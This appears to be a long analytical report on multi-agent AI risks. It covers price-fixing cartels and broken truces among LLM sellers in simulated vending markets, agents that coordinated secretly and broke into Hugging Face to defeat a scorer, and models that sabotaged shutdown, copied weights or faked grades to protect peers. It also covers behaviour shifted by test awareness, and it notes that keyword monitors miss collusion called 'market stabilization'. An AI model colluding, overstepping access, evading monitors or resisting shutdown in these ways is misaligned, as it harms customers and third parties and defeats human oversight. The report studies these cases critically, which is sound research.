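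Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the sellers. They could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it. In a simple market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, competing sellers also end up matching prices, at or just above their cost of 10. A shared price of 15 would be a cartel's price, but Anthropic gives no price or profit for this version, so readers can't check its judgement.

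In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in a market where sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another directly. How much they colluded also varied by model and with pressure from people in authority, such as oversight or demands for urgent results.

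### One model behind both sellers

Anthropic attributes the collusion in its pricing game partly to the similarity of the agents. Its other experiments also show this similarity. When 30 copies of a model started work on a game at the same time, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

Similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all chose the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards. When pricing agents are similar, they can all keep prices high, but they can also all start a price war at once.

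In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) use a mathematical model to study when a shared language model leads to high prices. Two sellers get price recommendations from the same language model, which has some tendency to favour the high price. Its developer periodically retrains it based on how well its recommendations performed. The outcome depends on fidelity, which is how closely each recommendation follows the language model's underlying tendency.

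In the market with two prices, for example, each seller earned 20 if both charged 7, and 18 if both charged 6. If their prices differed, the seller charging 6 earned 21 and the other earned 16. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the shared model leans towards 7 half the time and 6 the other half, and that each seller's recommendation follows the current lean with a fixed probability.

| Chance that a recommendation follows the lean | Average profit from advice to charge 7 | Average profit from advice to charge 6 |
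|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18.32 | 19.26 |
| 90% | 19.28 | 18.54 |
| 100% | 20.00 | 18.00 |

At 70%, the two sellers often get different advice, so a seller told to charge 7 is regularly undercut and does worse on average. Retraining then favours the low price. At 90%, a seller told to charge 7 usually has a rival that got the same advice, so retraining favours the high price.

The outcome also depends on the model's initial tendency. If the model leans towards 7 only a tenth of the time, advice to charge 7 earns 18.00 on average even at 90% fidelity, while advice to charge 6 earns 18.33, so the model drifts back to competition. Cao and Hu prove more generally that the market always becomes competitive below a critical level of fidelity. Above that level, either competitive or high prices can last, depending on the model's initial tendency. With perfect fidelity, prices become fully collusive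 unless the model began with no tendency towards the high price. Less frequent retraining on larger batches of results also makes high prices more secure, because a run of unusual results is less likely to push the model back towards competition.

The developer may want high fidelity for an innocent reason, since businesses like software that gives consistent answers. Neither seller in this model has to see the other's price, and neither responds to a price cut, so the usual test for punishment would not detect any. But the argument depends on retraining that rewards advice for the profit it earned, so it doesn't cover a language model that stays fixed. The concern is also weaker if sellers use different language models or feed in very different information of their own.

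### How Vending-Bench Arena works

The longest record of price agreements between current models comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. In its main test, Vending-Bench 2, one agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The agent finds suppliers, some of them dishonest, and haggles with them by email. It also stocks the machine, sets prices and pays daily fees. The score is the agent's final bank balance, and the published figure is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent has no competitors in this test, so it can't form a cartel.

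In the other version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human names hid which model ran each machine. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting is very profitable.

The instructions give the agents a reason to compete on rank as well as on profit. *Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, describes a prompt that threatens the less profitable agents with shutdown at the end of the year. If only rank counts, no seller benefits from an agreement that raises every seller's profit by the same amount, but a seller can gain a lot by proposing an agreement and then breaking it. The ranking and the known end date make broken promises more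 likely than they would be between companies that want steady profits and expect to deal with each other again.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena. The website Claude World reports that it did so independently and recruited all three competitors, including the older Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A cartel of every seller at a location is particularly bad for customers, because they have no cheaper machine nearby. Andon Labs later reported cartels involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, along with lies about refunds and attempts to control a rival's prices through its supplies.

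Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of those lies or attempts at control in Opus 4.8, and fewer cartels than with earlier models. The remaining cartels included agreements to divide up the market. In one exchange, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules allowed coordination, accepted the proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened rivals, in writing, with a price war if they didn't return to the agreed prices, which is the kind of threat economists look for in a cartel.

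High prices weren't always part of an agreement. Opus 4.8 sometimes charged far more than its competitors for a Coke and kept the price up after sales had stopped, describing this in its reasoning as premium positioning. Someone looking only at prices could mistake this for collusion, although it helped the other sellers and hurt Opus 4.8.

In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs and initiated every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last, which isn't surprising because customers look for the cheapest drink, so a seller outside a cartel can charge slightly less than its members and take their customers.

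Five runs are a small sample, so Andon Labs also ran 24 separate business simulations, 12 with each model. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The difference is in the same direction as in the Arena runs, but the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the rates of 75% and 33%.

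Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to rival agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. Andon Labs found that this didn't explain the whole difference between the two models, because the share of Fable 5's emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high.

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later, it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and reasoned that the deal could pass as "market stabilization". An agent's statement that it won't collude is therefore poor evidence of what it will do months into a simulated year, when its margins are shrinking.

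In the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 all joined price agreements and broke some of them. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one such agreement. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out within days. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14.

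Each seller has an incentive to undercut the agreed price of $2.15. If the three machines would together sell 30 bottles and share the sales equally, each seller earns $0.65 on each of 10 bottles, or $6.50. A seller that charges $2.14 can take all 30 sales and earn $19.20, if it has enough stock, while the others earn nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement after getting its rivals to commit to $2.15, which also gave it the exact price to undercut.

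TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These are counts rather than rates, so they don't show which agent was most reliable. An agent that broke 11 of 20 agreements would be more reliable than one that made two and broke both. Broken truces also benefit the simulated customers, at least while prices stay down. The figures are therefore better evidence of whether the agents keep promises to one another than of which agent harmed customers most.

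| Arena round | Agents | Price agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and three others | Opus 4.6 recruited all its rivals | – |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier models | Opus 4.8 behind both named rivals |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 began every cartel, and GPT-5.5 refused to join | Fable 5 last |
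| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | truces broken: two, 11 and one | about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 |

Opus 5 came second in the July round. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 earned its record balance of $11,182 alone, as an average over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, so price agreements can't have contributed to that score. TechRepublic mistakenly describes the balance as the result of competing against other machines. The Arena figures don't show how much the agreements were worth, because nobody has published what the three agents would have earned by competing without them.

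GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six Arena runs, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5, and still finished first. Its win suggests that bad conduct isn't necessary for success, although Sol did not always behave well, since it had proposed the $2.15 price floor.

### Does training explain the record?

Anthropic explains the change from Opus 4.7 in its report on Opus 4.8. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that try to take advantage of it. This training contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, so Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better but was worse at business.

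The solo scores fit this account. Opus 4.7 ended the year with $10,937 when set to reason as much as possible and $7,971 at a lower setting. Opus 4.8 ended with $2,992 at the highest setting and $5,787 at the lower one. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and paid suppliers about twice as much.

Price-fixing fits the explanation less well. Anthropic reported that Andon Labs found no clear cases of the concerning behaviour seen in earlier models, but Andon Labs itself described Opus 4.8 agreeing to fix prices and threatening a rival. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Anthropic meant only the solo test, the one its report discusses, because an agent without rivals can't fix prices. Either way, Opus 4.8 still formed cartels without the training. Some of the decline may also have come from Opus 4.8 having less contact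 with its rivals, rather than being more reluctant to collude.

Anthropic said it was working on new training to restore business skills without the dishonesty. Fable 5 formed more cartels than Opus 4.8 but earned less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test at every level of reasoning, so its collusion didn't come with a full recovery of business skill. Opus 5 recovered the skill and set a record, but it also broke its truces and invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. If Opus 5 received the new training, that training didn't prevent the dishonesty.

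Training at one company also can't explain what other companies' models did. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in June, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor in July. Both the model and its opponents had changed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Anthropic's comparison between successive releases can't isolate the effect of the business training either, because the releases also differ in other ways. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, one with the business training and one without, and run both against the same rivals.

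Tests outside a simulated market may not predict how a model behaves in it. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, based on an automated audit that places the model in a wide range of test conversations. That audit result can be accurate even though Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the Arena. Price agreements develop over months of simulated trading with particular rivals, and an audit made up mostly of shorter exchanges may be too brief for one to form. The report on Opus 5 has no section on Vending-Bench, unlike the report on Opus 4.8.

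### Oversight

Agents in the Arena can report one another, but this had little effect in the July round. Management sent the same automatic reply to every message, stating that it might or might not act, and never intervened. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. In another case, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because it saw no clear penalty.

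The prospect of a penalty can affect whether an agent agrees to fix prices. Opus 4.8 turned down a proposal to raise prices, reasoning that the deal was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs contrasts this with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that refuses because it might be caught may collude once it concludes that nobody is checking, so oversight has to do more than receive complaints.

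*Institutional AI* (2026) tested this more directly with agents that chose how much to produce. It ran 90 simulations under each of three arrangements: no rules against collusion, a written ban in the agents' instructions, or public rules that software enforced with penalties when it found evidence of coordination. Enforcement reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while the written ban made no reliable difference.

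That result strongly supports enforcement, but it doesn't mean that instructions never help. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. Coercing a subordinate differs from fixing a price, though, and each rival that joins a price agreement makes it more profitable for the rest. Fish and colleagues also showed that wording can shift prices without eliminating the problem. A company would therefore be unwise to rely on an instruction in the prompt to prevent price fixing.

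Enforcement depends on what monitoring software can detect. Andon Labs observed that Fable 5 would lie and fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates, from a single evaluation, that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that does serious harm. If so, a monitor that searches emails for "price-fixing" will catch careless cases but miss an agreement that the agents call market stabilization. Two sellers that get the same advice from a shared model leave no emails to search, so an overseer would have to compare their prices with a competitive benchmark.

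## Unsanctioned coordination between agents meant to work separately

Unsanctioned coordination occurs when agents with separate tasks share information or help one another against their principals' wishes. Sellers that fix a price all expect to earn more, but agents can also coordinate when the helper gains nothing. Suppose a company gives two AI agents the same exam to find out what each can do, and one leaves its answers where the other can read them. The helper's score stays the same, but the company no longer knows how good the other agent is.

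### Acting alike without any exchange

Like the agents that flooded the job queue, two agents that give the same wrong answer in the exam may simply be similar enough to make the same choice, without either having seen the other's work. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, and copying is unlikely because those 18 had all started at the same time. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The repeated prisoner's dilemma in which all the agents defected at once is a less clear case, because those agents could send messages.

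Such correlated behaviour can be dangerous even if no agent helps another. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of damaging a shared system on any given day. If they fail independently, no agent fails on about 37% of days, and hundreds almost never fail on the same day. If they always act alike, no agent fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. Both cases average one failure a day, so the difference doesn't show up in a test that measures only the average.

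Switching off all messages, as in the reservoir scenario, also separates correlation from coordination, because any similarities that remain in the agents' behavior don't depend on messages. Blocking messages won't remove those similarities, but using a mix of models might.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of what is known comes from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

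The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to have no contact with the others. Each was told to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and that only doing so through the specified flaw counted. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

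| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the store. OpenAI replaces it, which erases the board |
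| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts a new board and asks for ideas |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

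By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

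OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR's figures are consistent with both accounts. Among 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them. An AI made these classifications and METR had no time to check them closely, so the order of the two motives is more reliable than the exact numbers.

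The agents also divided up the work. One that had the same impossible task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began assigning jobs. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR traced the assignments of 9 back to it. Some agents looked for others that were almost out of budget and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin the persuaded agents' own tasks. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, then decided that the information would be worth more to the others. METR noticed no free-riding.

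Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

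The agents' behavior showed both correlation and coordination. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. This looks like two similar agents solving the same problem in the same way. The idea then spread, and METR found an agent that inspected a mailbox and deliberately copied it.

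METR's account has important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied almost entirely on records from 7 July onwards and couldn't question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The records were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out.

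### Protecting a peer from shutdown

Models have also helped one another in controlled experiments. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the experiments took place in a fictional company called OpenBrain. One agent either evaluated another agent's performance or managed the server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

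All eight models sometimes protected the other agent from shutdown by introducing errors into their work, disabling the shutdown process or copying the weights elsewhere. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some pretended to grade their peer accurately when they thought people were watching, but altered the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned preserving a peer.

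The behaviour was more common when the peer had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but it also occurred with peers that the model recognised as uncooperative. DIGIT presents 99% as the rate for the whole study, but Potter and colleagues give it as the highest rate they observed.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, repeated the core experiments with five of the models. It confirmed that they protect peers, and that they are more likely to do so when they have a good history of working together. But the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as often as an agent that might be shut down. The results therefore don't show a special loyalty among AIs, since a general reluctance to harm a colleague, perhaps learned from human writing, would explain them just as well.

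In the peer preservation experiments, one agent shielded another without necessarily being asked. Agents on the message board instead urged one another to take risks that could end their runs, so they were helping with a shared project rather than protecting each other. Both behaviours undermine oversight that relies on one AI to check another, because the checker may put the other agent's interests ahead of its own instructions.

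### Does safety carry over from agents to groups?

Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. In one version of the argument, each agent behaves well when tested alone, but in a group the other agents influence it through messages and examples that its test didn't include. The group may therefore do something that no member would have done alone.

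Suppose that one agent in a group of 100 breaks the rules unprompted. A second does so once it sees one rule-breaker, a third once it sees two, and so on up to the last, which needs to see 99. If each agent is tested alone, 99 of them pass, but when they run together, all 100 end up breaking the rules. Now suppose that the second agent needs to see two rule-breakers instead of one. Only the first agent breaks the rules, because every other agent needs to see at least two others do it. Testing the agents one at a time gives the same result for both groups.

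The example also shows that the argument requires at least one agent that misbehaves alone or an outside event that sets the group off, because nobody starts if every agent waits for another.

The agents in the Hugging Face case probably did not behave well alone. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that the research model had increasingly cheated and probed its surroundings during training. Testing single agents on impossible tasks might well have revealed the problem.

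Anderson adds that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these evaluations. According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, the instructions used in its products, or the second model that reviews risky actions. Some security monitoring still worked and raised the alert on 27 June, but staff decided it didn't require them to stop the run. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, its product instructions and software reduced the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold in some cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face therefore hadn't passed the kind of test the argument depends on, and they lacked safeguards that might have held them back.

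In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces for separate agents. Each agent could behave acceptably on its own piece while the whole operation did harm. But people designed that division of labour, so the case doesn't show agents leading one another to misbehave.

The evidence that the agents influenced one another is stronger. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's files, and participation then rose to over 90%. The agents that gave up their own chances after recruiters pressured them are even clearer evidence, because their choices helped the group and not themselves.

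Some of the rise may reflect new information rather than peer pressure. An agent that already wanted to cheat would switch to a method that had just worked. Twenty-one agents in METR's sample of 100 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group, far fewer than mentioned the scorer. Measuring the group's effect would require giving the same agents the same information from a neutral source, without messages from peers.

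Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, because they changed features of the interaction while keeping the agents' roles and instructions fixed. In their group discussions, the majority view tended to prevail even when the chairing agent had initially opposed it. When one agent appeared to have authority, others abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted its position. These are errors of judgement in staged roles, not attacks on a company, but some of these agents did abandon a sound position because of contact with others.

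The group did things that a single agent couldn't. For example, an agent's run normally ends before it can learn anything from how its work is scored, but agents on the board arranged for that information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. METR judges that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched some of the group's achievements.

The incident doesn't show whether a lone agent would have attacked Hugging Face if it had been able to. Anderson cites a more direct comparison by Shen and colleagues, in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did alone. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a group is safe because its members passed their tests, but it doesn't establish that well-behaved agents usually become dangerous together. The Hugging Face incident is a poor example of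 that because many of the agents involved were already misbehaving.

Anderson also suggests that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit help. He calls the evidence from this incident mixed. The agents did look for help when they were stuck, and they rebuilt a board two days after OpenAI erased the old one. But the group's main goal was still to pass a test, even after days of growth and a break-in at another company.

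### Training for teamwork and for independence

Developers want agents that can share a large job, so they train them to communicate. OpenAI trains its models to split up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It believes that this habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, an agent found a note that another agent had left in a shared system, realised that other agents were present and began using the system to communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

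OpenAI checked one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised communication was about equally common throughout, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have the collaboration tool, then compare how they respond to a stranger's note.

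Anderson also describes a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. He suspects that Anthropic uses training similar to OpenAI's but says this needs confirmation.

Training agents to resist one another contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. Anderson warns that such training may also tie an agent so closely to its current goal that it resists correction by people. Agents with conflicting orders may then turn to sabotage, as they did in the shared codebase. Rewarding each agent for its share of a joint result could give agents a reason to exaggerate their contributions or hide their work from colleagues.

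An AI grader that penalises bad behaviour may not help, because agents can learn during training to hide secret cooperation better if it still earns a high reward. Anderson also expects limits on message length to encourage a compressed style that people find harder to monitor.

A model can get better at rejecting false reports without getting worse at using helpful ones. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout became less reliable, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 was also the best at using facts that only one member of a group knew.

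But that skill wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because many of the messages on the board were accurate and useful. The agents needed to recognise that they weren't supposed to cooperate with the senders, however good the information was.

A developer could test for this by giving two agents separate tasks and having one ask the other for help. In some runs the request would come through an official tool that the principal had approved, and in others through a note left in a shared system. An agent that refuses both requests is failing to cooperate even when cooperation is approved, while one that accepts both could join another unsanctioned message board. The test should also give agents a clear way to report the unofficial note, because some of the few agents that thought about alerting someone in July saw no way to do it.

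## What a simulation shows about real deployments

In simulated vending businesses, Anthropic's Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A retailer thinking of letting the model run a real shop could draw any of three conclusions, which need very different evidence: that the model can form a cartel, that it does so in about three-quarters of these simulations, or that it will do so in about three-quarters of real shops.

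| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is possible | one genuine case, with records showing that nobody scripted it and no software error produced it |
| It occurs at a certain rate in the staged setting | many independent runs, a fixed definition and a reliable way of counting |
| It will occur at a certain rate in the world | evidence of how often real agents meet the same situations, and whether they respond to them in the same way |

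Cartels formed in nine of the 12 runs, which is enough to show that AI systems can form them. How often they do so in this staged setting is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 91%. The absence of a behaviour is also weak evidence that it won't occur, because a behaviour that never appears in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

The rate in the world is a sum over all the situations an agent meets:

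real rate = sum of (share of the time a situation arises × rate of the behaviour in that situation).

Suppose an agent joins a price agreement in 60% of the weeks when a rival proposes one, and starts one itself in 1% of the other weeks. In a simulation where a rival proposes an agreement every week, the agent colludes in 60% of weeks. If real rivals propose one in only 2% of weeks, the agent's rate of collusion is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.2%. The simulation would correctly measure how the agent responds to a proposal, but would overstate how often it colludes in the real market by a factor of about 27.

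### Simulated people who never settle

In many tests, language models play the people an AI agent deals with. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) tested whether these simulated people bargain plausibly. A regulator and four interested parties had 15 turns to agree on limits to banks' trading or on emergency power cuts, and the regulator would decide any unresolved issues. On each turn, one agent supported, opposed, conceded, made a counter-offer or left, and gave a short reason. A fixed rule counted the outcome as an agreement if at least two parties kept conceding through the closing turns or nearly everyone ended in support.

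Without a structured notebook for tracking the negotiation, the agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. Turning on the models' reasoning mode changed how they failed. In the power-cut scenario, agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same path. A researcher who checked only for variety would have approved these agents, but none of the runs ended in agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-offer on every turn of every run.

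When each agent kept private notes under five headings, such as its own concessions and the open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. A ready-made digest that the agents could only read did not increase agreement in this way. But the agents with notes were still unrealistic. Almost all their agreements were compromises, and Andric knows of no human bargaining in which every negotiation ends the same way. Real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time.

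Holding out might have been sensible, since the parties faced no penalty for leaving the decision to the regulator. Andric answers that simple scripted agents, which conceded more as time ran out, agreed in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules. This shows that agreement was possible, but those agents were programmed to concede. Only a test with people in the same scenario could show how often real lobbyists would settle, and the study didn't include one.

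By contrast, the agents who debated the Kendall Square site gave way more easily than committed residents would. The simulated people a developer uses to test an AI negotiator could therefore be too stubborn or too quick to give in, and no single correction would fix both.

The choice of model may be part of the problem. Companies train chat assistants to answer in one consistent voice, while people vary. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with the base models behind them, which have learned only to continue text. The base models predicted human speakers' next remarks more accurately and reproduced more of the variety in those remarks. Results were best when a base model wrote several replies and an assistant chose among them. But the study tested single remarks, and the failure in the negotiations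 became visible only at the end. Andric expects base models to sample human behaviour better but notes that they rarely keep to the format his negotiations require.

### Agents that recognise a test

An AI system that plays itself may still act differently in a test than it would in real use. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of high and low levels of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Half the prompts opened with an added statement that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values.

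With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, by amounts ranging from 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which ended close to zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. This happened mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, while the relative weight of civilian casualties didn't clearly increase overall. An evaluator therefore couldn't recover the answers models give without the sentence by adding 13 points back.

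Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Both versions were plainly hypothetical, so the 13 points measure the effect of announcing a test, not the gap between a test and real use. Agents in business simulations usually aren't told they are in a simulation and have to infer it. Some seem to notice. Fable 5, for example, ruled out price-fixing "even in a simulation". *Emergence World*, an announcement of simulations by Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents, describes an agent that tried to find out whether its billboard posts could influence humans outside the simulation.

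An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it believes that no real customer will suffer. A tester who finds remarks in the transcripts voicing this suspicion can't tell from them alone whether the measured rate of bad behavior is too low or too high.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Small choices by the builder can also change how often a behaviour occurs in a simulation. Andric's notebook changed most endings, and the four simulated AI companies held back in the race for compute when the scoring rule gave more weight to conduct. Emergence AI's simulations combine several of these difficulties and produced a widely repeated claim.

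*Emergence World*, the company's research paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes five copies of a town with ten agents each. Four of the towns each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture. Agents spent credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could pass laws by vote, and they had tools for punching, stealing and arson, although the rules forbade all three. Each run was planned to last 15 days. The table gives the company's announced figures.

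| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Emergence AI announced that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, had used intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggested that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, repeated the claim, describing the behavior as "theft, coercion, and other misconduct". In Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, argues that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system stays within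 set limits. Emergence AI builds agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in that question.

The claim rests on three actions by one agent. Two Claude agents lived in the mixed town, and one of them, Lovely, broke no rules. The other, Kade, did so only after Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. (The paper's main crime count leaves out threats, so it would include only the thefts.)

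Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and broke rules three times. The agent with the same role in the all-Claude town took 1,826 actions and broke no rules. At Kade's rate, we would expect about 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 26% if every action were independent. But Kade's three violations were all part of one quarrel. If they are counted as a single episode, the chance of seeing none rises to about 64%.

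The other nine agents in the all-Claude town also committed no crimes, which strengthens the comparison. If they were as active as Kade's counterpart, the ten agents took about 18,000 actions in total. The two Claude agents in the mixed town had one episode in 8,168 actions. At that rate, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing no episodes in 18,000 actions.

A larger count wouldn't show why Kade stole, because the all-Claude town had neither an arsonist nor other companies' models. Kade may retaliate against any attacker. Both thefts were from Flora, which fits retaliation better than a general decline in standards. Adding a scripted arsonist to an all-Claude town would help separate the explanations. If Kade still stole from the arsonist, provocation would be enough to explain the thefts. If Kade stole from bystanders after only watching others steal, that would be better evidence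 that it had learned norms from them.

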